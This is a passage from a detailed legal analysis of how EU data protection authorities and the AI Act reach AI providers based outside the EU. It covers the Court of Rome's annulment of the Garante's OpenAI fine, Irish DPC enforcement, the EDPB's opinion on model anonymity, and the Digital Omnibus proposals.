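Judge Damiana Colla rejected this distinction in the Court of Rome's judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). She reasoned that the Board would not have written "mainly" if it had wanted to exclude finished breaches. In her view, the word meant only that a company is more likely to open an office during a long breach than a short one.

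She was also concerned about legal certainty. It is not always clear whether a breach has ended. If that determined which authority could act, a court would have to examine the merits of a case just to decide whether the authority could bring it. Different authorities could also end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here. She added that other authorities with open cases against OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

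Both sides invoked the maxim *tempus regit actum*, under which the law in force at the time of an act governs it. OpenAI applied it to the decision of November 2024, and the Garante applied it to the breaches of 2022 and 2023. The judge thought it did not help the Garante because the law had stayed the same between those dates and only the facts had changed, when OpenAI gained an Irish establishment.

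A national authority can still act in a cross-border case if the matter affects only its own country, if it needs an urgent temporary measure, or if the lead authority declines the case. The judge found that none of these exceptions applied.

### How good the court's argument is

The judgment is a mostly convincing reading of the 2019 opinion. The phrase "every pending proceeding" leaves little room for an exception, and the unreported leak shows why the judge worried about certainty. A company has 72 hours after learning of a leak to notify the authority. The Garante treated the breach of that duty as finished when the time ran out, but one could equally argue that it continued until OpenAI sent the notification.

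However, the sentence with "mainly" supports the Garante more than the judge allowed. The Board explained that a change of office can matter only if the company's breach lasted for a period of time. It seems to have meant offices that open during a breach. The authorities in the ChatGPT task force apparently read it the same way in 2024, since a footnote in their report, which Cross-Border Data Forum cites, mentions transfer for continuing and continuous breaches.

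The bigger difficulty is the text of the GDPR, which outranks the opinion, described by the judge herself as soft law. Article 56 makes the lead authority responsible only for "cross-border processing", which requires an EU establishment, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. Read literally, the GDPR therefore did not treat its use of data at the launch as cross-border processing, and each national authority remained responsible for its own territory. This argument looks stronger for the Garante than the one it made from the opinion.

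The judge also cited two rulings, from 2022 and 2023, by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, in which the Garante's power depended on a company or a stable organisation in Italy. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) describes the new judgment as part of a consistent line of case law. That description seems generous, because the two rulings, taken literally, would prevent the Garante from fining any company without an Italian presence, while the judge accepted that it had opened the OpenAI case lawfully.

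### What remains undecided

The court accepted the first ground of appeal and did not examine the other nine, which included OpenAI's arguments on its legal basis for training, on transparency and on the size of the fine. It therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. It made each side bear its own costs because the legal question was new. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante's findings were hard to contest, but the fine was open to question because it came close to the €20 million fine Clearview received for mass biometric surveillance.

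The Garante could appeal to the Court of Cassation. *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, listed no appeal in late November 2026, though the Garante may have filed one without announcing it. Italian procedure normally allows six months from the day the court files its full judgment, plus the August recess. The judge signed the text on 23 March and it became public on 28 May. The time limit expired in late October if the court filed the judgment close to the first date, or runs until late December if it filed close to the second.

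An appeal would matter beyond this case because a court of last instance normally has to ask the EU's Court of Justice about unclear points of EU law. How a new office affects earlier breaches seems to be such a point.

### Whether anyone can still judge the launch of ChatGPT

*Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) argues that the Rome judgment may have left the launch without any regulator. The court explained why the Garante had lost power over the case, but not how the Irish DPC could have gained power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. Christakis and Monga doubt that the DPC did, because a lead authority's power comes from the establishment. The 72-hour deadline for reporting the leak had probably passed before OpenAI incorporated its Irish company.

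ADVANT Nctm more optimistically thinks that the case has only been transferred and that the Irish DPC will presumably deal with it. This is what the Board intended in 2019. It would also be awkward for OpenAI to tell an Irish court that the DPC had no power over the launch after persuading an Italian court that only the DPC had that power. But this would not legally prevent OpenAI from making the argument, and the wording of the GDPR would support it.

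The enforcement gap is probably narrower than Christakis and Monga suggest. They write that Ireland had no connection to the conduct at the time, but ChatGPT was also available in Ireland, so the DPC had the same power over the launch there as the Garante had in Italy. Some alleged breaches, including training without an adequate legal basis, may also have continued after February 2024, and the DPC can examine those as lead authority. Short-lived conduct that had already ended, such as the failure to report the leak to the Garante, is the most likely to escape enforcement.

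### What other providers could do

Christakis and Monga illustrate the problem using DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities were examining with no lead authority. If the company opened an EU office a month before one of them issued a fine, that fine and every other pending one would be invalid under the court's reasoning.

A letterbox office would not give DeepSeek an EU establishment, because the European Data Protection Board requires a real and lasting office. DeepSeek's representative in Vienna does not count as an establishment either. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, has already shown that it will check such claims, as it did with Luka's supposed Dutch company.

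But a provider could perhaps move all its open cases to one lead authority by putting a genuine sales team in one EU city, even if its engineers and executives stayed in Hangzhou. A company with a single EU office also gets a lead authority under Article 56, and the Board's strict 2024 opinion on main establishments does not cover such companies.

The table applies the 2019 opinion to the other cases, on the assumption that each company now opened a genuine EU office.

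| Case | Stage | Probable effect of the new office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearview, fines in four countries | Decided, no appeal | None |
| Replika, Italian fine | Decided, under appeal | None, because the Garante decided first |
| Replika, Italian inquiry into training | Opened in April 2025 | Moves to the lead authority if still open |
| DeepSeek, Italian ban | In force, investigation left open | The ban stands, the investigation moves |
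| DeepSeek, other national cases | Investigations opened in 2025 | Move to the lead authority if still open |

A company that wanted to avoid fines would therefore have to open its office early. Clearview would gain nothing from one now.

### Ireland as the lead authority for AI companies

Several authorities had begun looking into ChatGPT before OpenAI's Irish establishment legally existed, including the Garante, the Spanish, French and Polish authorities, and some of the German ones. The Polish case began with a complaint by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about biographical details that ChatGPT had made up. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, an official from another country's authority said shortly after the Italian fine that the authority's own decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear soon, but it never appeared.

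The judge does not name the authorities that sent their files to the Irish DPC. By June 2026, more than two years after becoming the lead authority, the DPC had not published a decision on the launch of ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether it is still investigating or has put the files aside.

The DPC has been more visible with companies whose European headquarters have long been in Dublin. In August 2024 it urgently asked the Irish High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the proceedings ended in September. No lead authority had used such powers over AI before. The DPC could go to a court with jurisdiction over a company in Dublin, whereas the Garante had to rely on OpenAI's willingness to obey its 2023 ban.

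The X case was quick but did not produce a ruling on whether a company may train a model on public posts without asking the people who wrote them. In April 2025, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of posts for Grok.

Meta planned to train its language models on public content that adults had posted on Facebook and Instagram, under a privacy policy due to take effect on 26 June 2024. That month, after intensive talks with the DPC, it agreed to pause the plan throughout the EEA without the DPC going to court. The DPC used the pause to ask the EDPB for an opinion on AI models. Meta resumed in May 2025, after improving its notices and objection process, removing identifying details from the data and filtering the model's output.

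noyb had filed a complaint asking the Garante to forbid Meta to use people's data for AI without their consent, and to issue an urgent order before the new policy took effect. The pause gave people almost a year in which Meta did not use their posts, and better ways to refuse afterwards. But Meta kept the central feature of its plan. It still trains on public posts unless the user objects, so it uses the public posts of anybody who missed the notice. Cross-Border Data Forum therefore overstates the change when it reports that the new conditions bore little resemblance to the original proposal.

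noyb's complaint also alleged that Meta and the DPC had probably reached an agreement about the plan beforehand. If so, the DPC changed its position within weeks. noyb's complaint, and the possibility that another authority would issue an urgent order of its own, may have helped to bring about the pause.

### Uncollected fines and the case for negotiation

noyb accuses the DPC of having "de facto not enforced the GDPR against US Big Tech". Its main evidence is that companies have paid only 0.6% of the fines that the DPC has announced, a figure it published in September 2025, as PPC Land (2026) reports. noyb also objected to the appointment that month of Niamh Sweeney as one of the three Irish commissioners, because she had worked for Meta for nearly eight years.

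Fines stay unpaid during long appeals, so the collection rate reflects the Irish courts more than the DPC's willingness to enforce. Meta is still contesting the €1.2 billion fine it received in 2023. Other evidence is more damaging to the DPC. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against it for refusing to investigate part of a complaint about Meta, which noyb had filed on the day the GDPR took effect in 2018. In the WhatsApp case, other authorities objected to the DPC's draft decision, and the EDPB made it raise the fine, which was set at €225 million in 2021. A national authority can therefore still influence the outcome after a case moves to the DPC.

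Cases also don't usually move from an active regulator to a passive one. Only 1.3% of GDPR cases in the EEA ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, according to EDPB data that PPC Land cites. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totalling €47,000. The Garante is unusually active, so a company gains more by moving its case from Rome to Dublin than from Lisbon to Dublin.

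The argument for the Irish approach is that X and Meta changed their conduct within weeks of the DPC's intervention, while a fine might have taken years to have any effect. This argument is strong when a company is about to start training, because a person's data is hard to remove from a finished model. It is weaker for past conduct, because a negotiated change does not address the data OpenAI used in 2022 or establish for other companies whether such use was lawful. Only a reasoned decision that survives in court can settle that question, and by June 2026 no European authority had one on the launch of a generative AI service.

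### How the Garante could still fine Meta

On 14 November 2026 the Garante fined Meta's Irish company €805 million over the Facebook app for Android phones, almost seven times the total of all European fines on AI providers with no EU office. Meta argued that only the Irish authority could act. The Garante rejected this because its case rested on a different law, the ePrivacy Directive, which has no one-stop-shop (Wraight, 2026, *Italy's Garante fines Meta €805m over Facebook access to Android photos*).

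The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the privacy of electronic communications. Under the rule behind most cookie banners, a company needs the user's consent before it stores information on their device or reads information already there, unless this is necessary for the service. Each EU country implements the directive through its own law and chooses who enforces it. In Italy the rule is Article 122 of the Privacy Code, and the Garante enforces it.

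Since 2023 the Facebook app has offered users suggestions for posts based on the pictures in their phone's gallery. The Garante's technical analysis found that Meta asked for access to the gallery with a single permission for the whole app, after a vague notice about enabling "other features". The suggestions were on by default. A user who granted full permission gave the app usually permanent access to their entire photo archive, and neither the user nor the Garante could check which pictures it used.

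The Garante held that reading the phone without valid consent was a breach even if no picture left the device and nobody was harmed. It took into account the roughly 20 million Android users in Italy, a 2019 decision against the company and poor cooperation during the investigation. According to imgpress' *Facebook* (2026), it gave Meta 60 days to ask for separate consent and to switch the feature off by default, including for people who had already granted the permission. Meta intends to appeal (Milwaukee Sun's *Meta to appeal Italy's €805 million fine over user photos*).

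Meta's argument about Irish jurisdiction will probably fail. France's highest administrative court rejected a similar one in 2022, when it upheld a €100 million fine that the CNIL had imposed on Google over cookies. Other parts of the decision against Meta may be more vulnerable, such as the amount of the fine, which is about 0.47% of Meta's worldwide turnover.

This route could work against AI companies with an Irish office, for instance if a chatbot app read a user's contacts or photographs without proper consent. It would not reach most of what the authorities have complained about, because the rule covers taking information from a device, not scraping web pages or later uses of the data. The Garante did not examine whether Meta had trained AI on the pictures, which Meta denies. Training would fall under the GDPR, so the Irish authority would handle it. The Garante has reserved the right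 to examine separately a feature from 2026 that processes gallery pictures in the cloud.

The route may also close, because the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed moving the consent rule for personal data on devices into the GDPR, which would probably bring the rule under the one-stop-shop.

### When to take the decision

The Garante could hardly have finished its whole case against OpenAI before 15 February 2024. It took just over nine months to get from formal charges to a decision. At that pace, it would have had to send the charges by early May 2023, before OpenAI had answered the Garante's first questions.

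The Garante could have ruled separately on the unreported leak and the missing age check in the summer or autumn of 2023, and that decision would have been final before Ireland took over. It knew within days of the leak that OpenAI had not notified it, and it could rule on that without understanding how a language model works. The missing age check was just as clear. The harder questions about training could have followed. Instead, more than four months passed between OpenAI's first answers in May and the Garante's next questions in October.

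Splitting a case would make the fines smaller, and the company could argue that the second decision punishes it again for the same conduct. A hurried decision can also be overturned in court. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, although the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

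An authority can at least find out how much time it has by searching company registers for new subsidiaries and asking the provider, in its first list of questions, whether and when it plans to open an EU office. OpenAI Ireland existed for almost 11 months before the DPC recognised it, so there was clear warning.

If the office opens before the authority has decided the case, the safest course is to send everything to the new lead authority at once, including the parts that look finished. The Garante instead spent more than eight months on a decision that the court annulled. It could have given the DPC its evidence and a proposed outcome, then objected if the Irish draft was too lenient. If the DPC produced no draft, the Garante could have tried the urgency procedure, as Norway did over Meta in 2023.

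## Which AI risks data protection law covers

Even an authority that keeps its case and decides in time can act only on the use of personal data, because that is all the GDPR regulates. A companion chatbot uses personal data in every conversation, so an authority has many ways to challenge it. A model that finds security holes in software may need almost no personal data, which would leave an authority few ways to challenge it.

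### The duties authorities have applied to AI

| Duty | GDPR article | What the company has to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | 6 | Have a valid ground for each use of data, including training | The Garante's decision on OpenAI, later annulled |
| Transparency | 12 to 14 | Tell people how it uses their data, even if it scraped the data | The Garante's fine on Character Technologies |
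| Accuracy | 5(1)(d) and 16 | Keep data about people correct, and correct it on request | noyb's complaints about ChatGPT |
| Protection by design and default | 25 | Build safeguards into the service, for instance for children | The Garante's fine on Character Technologies |
| Impact assessment | 35 | Assess a risky use before starting it | The DPC's inquiry into Google's PaLM 2 model, opened in September 2024 |
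| Limits on automated decisions | 22 | Leave important decisions to a machine only in a few cases, and offer human review | The Hamburg authority's €492,000 fine on a finance company in 2025 |

The impact assessment is the closest of these to safety testing, because the company must do it in advance. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the DPC said it had not seen an assessment. Google launched Bard in the EU a month later, with clearer information and more controls for users. But companies normally keep their assessments to themselves. Under Article 36 a company must consult the authority only if it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, and few companies will reach that conclusion about their own product.

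The GDPR also requires companies to use personal data fairly, and this duty could cover more than any in the table. Companies may not use data in a way that is "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading" to the person concerned. An authority could try to enforce this duty against a provider whose chatbot manipulates its users, but so far decisions on AI providers have rested mainly on more specific duties.

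### When a model counts as anonymous

Developers often argue that a trained model contains only numbers and no personal data. If they are right, the GDPR covers the collection of training data and the users' prompts, but not the model. The Hamburg authority took roughly this view of language models in a July 2024 discussion paper. In September 2024 the Irish DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on the question, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

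The Board considers that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, even though nobody could identify which parameter holds a particular name. According to the Board, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. This must be true for every person in the training data, given the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

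Some models cannot pass this test. The EDPB's examples are a model tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice and a model designed to answer questions about particular people in its training data.

Other developers have to provide evidence, and should be able to show how they chose and filtered their sources and how they tested the finished model. They can test for membership inference, where an attacker works out whether a given person's data was in the training set, and for regurgitation, where the model repeats its training text. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried, and a model open to the public needs tougher tests than one that only employees can use. If a developer cannot document any of this, the authority can find that the developer has failed to demonstrate compliance, which helps when the authority has no way of inspecting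 a model in California.

A general chatbot would probably struggle. The Board cites work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who in 2020 got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

### The test for legitimate interests

Developers who scrape the web usually rely on legitimate interests, because they cannot ask millions of strangers for consent. To do so, they must meet all three of the EDPB's conditions.

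1. It has a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, precisely described and real. Building a chatbot to help users can qualify. Collecting data in case it proves useful would be too speculative.
2. It needs the data for that interest. The authority checks whether there is a less intrusive way to get the same result and whether the amount of data is proportionate.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's. Much depends on what they could reasonably expect, given where they posted the data, their privacy settings, and whether they even know it is online.

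A developer that scraped a public cycling forum would easily meet the first condition. It might fail the second if it kept members' names when it could have removed them with little effort. For the third, an authority would consider whether members realised that anyone could read the forum and whether the site's instructions to crawlers forbade scraping.

If the balancing test goes against the developer, the developer can add safeguards, but measures the GDPR already requires do not count. The Board suggests leaving time between collection and training so that people can object, letting anyone opt out without giving a reason, replacing names with invented ones, and letting people report that a model has memorised something about them.

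The test is sensible, but its results aren't very predictable. The Board doesn't weight the factors, so two careful authorities could disagree about the same forum.

The opinion also leaves out sensitive data, perhaps the biggest legal problem for scraping. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate out the sensitive items, the ban on using sensitive data covers the whole set if it contains even one such item and no exception applies. One post about somebody's depression would be enough, even if it is public, unless the writer clearly meant to make the information available to everyone. Read strictly, this would make almost any large scrape of the web illegal, but no authority seems to have enforced it that strictly against a language model developer.

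### What can happen to a model trained unlawfully

An authority that finds unlawful training can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset it had no right to use. If partial erasure is impossible, the EDPB accepts that an authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, so an authority would consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, what deletion would cost, and whether the developer could retrain the model without the data.

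No European authority is publicly known to have ordered a developer to delete a language model. The closest European orders require Clearview to delete its data on people in several countries. In the United States, the FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, required it to delete the face recognition algorithms it had built with users' pictures. South Korea's regulator has also ordered the destruction of models.

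European authorities have reasons not to order a large model deleted. Millions of people may use it, and most of its training data may be lawful, so a court could easily find deletion excessive. Cases also take longer than models stay in use. By the time the Garante fined OpenAI in November 2024, the company had replaced the model behind the first ChatGPT. Ordering that model deleted would have changed little unless the order also covered later models trained on the same data.

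If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the authority decides case by case whether the developer's later use of it is also unlawful. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running it and that the earlier breach does not affect its later use. A developer could therefore train first, anonymise afterwards and risk only a fine. Italian law may be stricter, because Article 2-decies of the Privacy Code, which the EDPB mentions in a footnote, forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules. The Garante could try to apply this ban to a model containing such data.

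### Five harms

| Harm | Main ground for action | What the GDPR does not reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A child using a companion chatbot | Legal basis, age checks, default settings | Most of what the chatbot says |
| A false statement about a named person | Accuracy, rights to correction and erasure | Statements about groups or unidentifiable people |
| A faked nude image | No legal basis for using the photograph | Images of invented people |
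| An automated credit refusal | Limits on automated decisions, right to an explanation | Most decisions that a human really makes |
| A model able to carry out cyberattacks | None that concerns the ability itself | How dangerous the model is |

When a child confides in a companion chatbot, the provider stores what the child says, so nearly every GDPR duty applies. If the provider relies on consent, Article 8 requires a parent's agreement for children under 16, though national law can set a lower age, no lower than 13. In the Replika and Character.AI cases, the Garante's remedies mostly concerned who could use the service and what users were told. The GDPR has no rule on how a chatbot should talk to a 15-year-old who is properly allowed to use it, or on how far the provider may go to bring them back each evening. An authority could argue that using a lonely teenager's confidences to keep them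 online is unfair. If the user is a lonely adult and the provider has met the formal requirements, unfairness might be the only argument left.

Data protection law covers false statements about named people, and noyb has brought two complaints about them. It filed one with the Austrian authority in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to the Irish DPC, which began handling it in September 2024.

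The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, involved a much more serious error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town and the number of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave this answer. noyb argued that the false claim might still be in the model, and asked the authority to order its removal and fine OpenAI. No decision on either complaint seems to be public.

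The legal ground is strong, because a false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data. The remedy is harder, because OpenAI has no file on Holmen containing a conviction that someone could correct. The model generates each answer from probabilities, so blocking his name may be the only quick fix, and that hides the error without correcting it. Regulators also disagree on how accurate a chatbot must be. The ICO suggested in 2024 that it depends on the purpose, so a tool for writing fiction need not be accurate about people. The EDPB's task force was stricter about ChatGPT, since users are likely to believe its answers.

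When a user uploads a photograph to make a fake nude, the photograph is personal data, and so is the fake, because it shows a recognisable person. The victim has not agreed to the use of either, and it is hard to think of another legal basis. The exception for purely personal activities may cover a user who keeps the picture to himself, but not one who posts it publicly. The law is therefore clear enough, but the operator is hard to find, as with Clothoff. A direct ban would be simpler to apply, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps in June 2026.

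**An automated credit refusal** is the best covered of the five risks. Under Article 22, a company may leave a decision with serious effects entirely to a machine only if a contract makes it necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision.

In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. Under that reading, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it would not know how the score was produced. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer had been refused a phone contract costing €10 a month. The court held that such customers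 are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. If the agency claims trade secrets, it must show them to the authority or court, which decides what to disclose.

The Hamburg fine was imposed under the same rules. The finance company had automatically rejected credit card applications despite the applicants' good credit records, then failed to give proper reasons when they asked.

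When a model can carry out cyberattacks, the GDPR covers only the personal data involved, not the model's ability to attack. The developer needs a legal basis for any personal data in its training material. A hospital must protect its patients' records and report the leak if an attack exposes them. But an authority cannot use the GDPR to make a developer test whether its model can break into networks, or to delay the release of a model that can. If the model is anonymous in the European Data Protection Board's sense, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, however dangerous it is.

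An authority could look for an unrelated breach, such as a poor privacy notice, and ban the service for that. The developer would fix the notice and ask the authority to lift the ban. The developer could also argue in court that the authority had used its powers for a purpose the law did not intend, and it might well win.

### The case for using data protection law

The GDPR's most obvious advantage is that authorities can use it now. The Garante acted against ChatGPT while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The GDPR also has no size threshold, so its main duties apply to a start-up with ten employees as well as to Google. This matters because companion apps and fake-image sites can do a lot of harm with few staff.

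Supporters of data protection law also value its neutrality, meaning that it applies the same rules to every technology. At a European Parliament hearing, Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member leading work on the proposed changes, warned that special rules for AI would end this neutrality, according to the IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*. Latvia's government raised the same objection in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), adding that an exception for one technology could fragment the law. In July 2024, the EDPB urged governments to give data protection authorities a large role in supervising high-risk AI, citing their independence and experience. The EDPB consists of those authorities, so it was recommending its own members, though few other regulators had handled AI cases at the time.

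### The case against

Nadezhda Purtova, a legal scholar, argued in *The law of everything* (2018) that the definition of personal data is becoming so broad that nobody will be able to comply with the law or enforce it properly. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, similarly criticises an enforcement culture that resists any meaningful limit on the term. The cyberattack example suggests the opposite complaint, that the law is too narrow. Both complaints can be right, because the GDPR applies to a cycling club's membership list but may not apply to a model that can break into a bank.

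Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is a weak remedy for harmful algorithms, because it depends on individuals who have little time or expertise. Martin Tisné argued in *The Data Delusion* (2020) that protecting each person's data is not enough when the harm is collective. If a lender's model treats a whole district as risky, applicants can contest their own refusals but not the treatment of the district as a whole. Individual remedies have the same limit when people lose jobs to AI or generated articles flood an election.

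This criticism applies more to individual rights than to the authorities, which can examine a whole system without waiting for a complaint. In 2021 the Garante fined the Italian food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to check that its system for rating riders did not discriminate. But authorities can bring such cases only where the system uses personal data, and the cases take a lot of work.

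Many authorities lack the staff to investigate the more technical AI risks. Most of the authorities interviewed for a 2024 report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights described shortages of money and people. Technical experts are especially hard to hire because AI companies pay far more. An authority can check a sign-up page with a phone, but judging a developer's claim that its model resists membership inference attacks takes someone who could carry out such an attack.

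Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, criticised countries for applying the GDPR inconsistently in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Authorities' views on AI partly support his criticism. Hamburg's data protection authority and the Board reached different conclusions about whether language models contain personal data, and the Board's opinion leaves most questions for each authority to decide case by case.

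Data protection law therefore seems well suited to regulating AI that handles information about individuals, but poorly suited to judging what a model can do. Hiring more staff would help authorities use the law against chatbots and credit scores, but wouldn't help them address cyberattacks.

### The proposal to ease the GDPR for AI

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would state in the GDPR that companies may develop AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* describes the EDPB's February 2026 joint opinion with the EU's own data protection supervisor. The two bodies called the legitimate interests provision unnecessary because companies can already rely on that basis in some cases. They welcomed an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets by accident, but wanted clearer limits. They strongly opposed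 narrowing the definition of personal data.

The member states' governments settled their position on 21 October 2026. The table compares that position with the Commission's proposal and current law, based mainly on Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*.

| Subject | Now | Commission | Member states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate interests for AI | Possible, case by case | Stated in a new article | Stated in a new article |
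| Sensitive data in training sets | Banned unless an exception applies | New exception for incidental data | Same idea: delete what is found or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from others |
| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrower | Unchanged |
| Data with names replaced by codes | Depends on the case | Commission may help define when it is no longer personal | Not personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone |
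| Reporting a leak to the authority | Within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | Within 96 hours, if the risk is high | Within 96 hours, if the risk is high |

Max Schrems of noyb called the result "digital expropriation". noyb reads the new article as presuming that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights. Cornelißen thinks the balancing test still applies, because the new article refers to the provision that contains it. The IAPP reports that Ana Gallego Torres, a senior Commission official, also told Parliament that developers would still have to meet the conditions for legitimate interests. Cornelißen's reading seems more natural, but developers would certainly argue that the legislators had already done most of the balancing, and a cautious authority might accept that.

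noyb also dismisses the safeguards in the text, including the right to object, as duties that apply anyway. That is true where a company relies on legitimate interests. The governments' version would extend the right to every legal basis, however, and today it does not apply to data that a company uses under a contract. On the other hand, the Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, whereas under the ordinary rule a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

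*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb writes that it passed with Germany's support. Germany may have backed the AI article and rejected the package for other reasons, since its reported objections concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact study.

Parliament has not adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June 2026 that largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that the camps were still far apart in early October. Rudl expects a position in February 2027, but that date may slip. *Digital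 Omnibus*, an undated article by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament paused its talks after a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Negotiations with the governments can start only once Parliament has adopted a position.

The biggest change for authorities would be in cases about training. The exception for incidental sensitive data would remove the argument that one post about depression makes a whole scrape illegal. A developer that buys coded records could also claim that it holds no personal data, and the authority would first have to show that the developer can identify people. Authorities could rarely fine companies for failing to report small leaks.

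Most of what the Garante found against Character.AI would still be a breach. The governments would also leave the consent rule for reading data from phones in the ePrivacy Directive, and data protection authorities would still supervise it. A national authority could therefore still use that rule to fine a company with an Irish office, such as Meta, without going through the DPC.

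## What the EU AI Act adds against providers abroad

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (AI Act), adopted in 2024, applies to AI models and products whether or not they use personal data, so it covers risks that data protection law misses, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also makes the European Commission the only enforcer for the models behind the main chatbots, so a provider can't change its regulator by opening an office in Dublin. The Commission would still find it hard to collect a fine from a provider in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

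The GDPR and the AI Act apply side by side, so Italy's Garante can pursue a provider over its chatbot's privacy notice while the Commission investigates the model behind the chatbot.

### Which foreign providers the Act covers

Under Article 2, the Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Offering a model free of charge or as a download counts as putting it on the market. The Act also covers a foreign company if people in the EU use what its system produces, such as a firm in Delhi that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Lyon. The 2026 amendments did not change these territorial rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the amendments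 in the text of the Act.

Coverage is easier to prove under the AI Act than under the GDPR in one respect. The Garante had to show that DeepSeek was still serving people in Italy after its app was no longer in the Italian app stores. The AI Act treats the EU as a single market, so a provider that leaves Italy but stays in Germany is still covered.

In another respect the Act is narrower, because Article 2 has no equivalent of the GDPR's rule on monitoring. If a company scrapes data on Europeans but sells only to Americans, the GDPR may apply to it, but the AI Act probably doesn't.

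### The authorised representative

Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. Article 22 imposes a similar duty for high-risk systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, but that duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

This representative has more duties than a GDPR representative, who mainly keeps a record and answers letters. It must check that the provider has written the required technical documentation and met its other duties. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act.

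The representative must end its mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. A GDPR representative has no such duty and can keep representing a company that ignores orders.

The AI Office could therefore get a warning from someone who has seen the provider's documents. But the provider chooses and pays its representative, and a firm known for resigning would not attract many clients. A resignation would also leave the AI Office without a contact in the EU just when it needed one. However, a provider that failed to replace its representative would commit a breach that is very easy to prove.

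Providers of open-source models with public weights do not need a representative unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations. DeepSeek may therefore need no representative for some of its models under the AI Act, although the Greek authority made it appoint one under the GDPR. Neither law makes the representative pay the provider's fines.

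### The Commission's powers over models

The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. They build on one another:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand technical access, including to source code, and appoint outside experts.
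3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for breaking the rules and also for refusing documents or access.

The table compares these powers with those of a data protection authority, where the provider has no EU office.

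| | Data protection authority | Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can act | Each national authority, for its own country | Only the Commission, for the whole EU |
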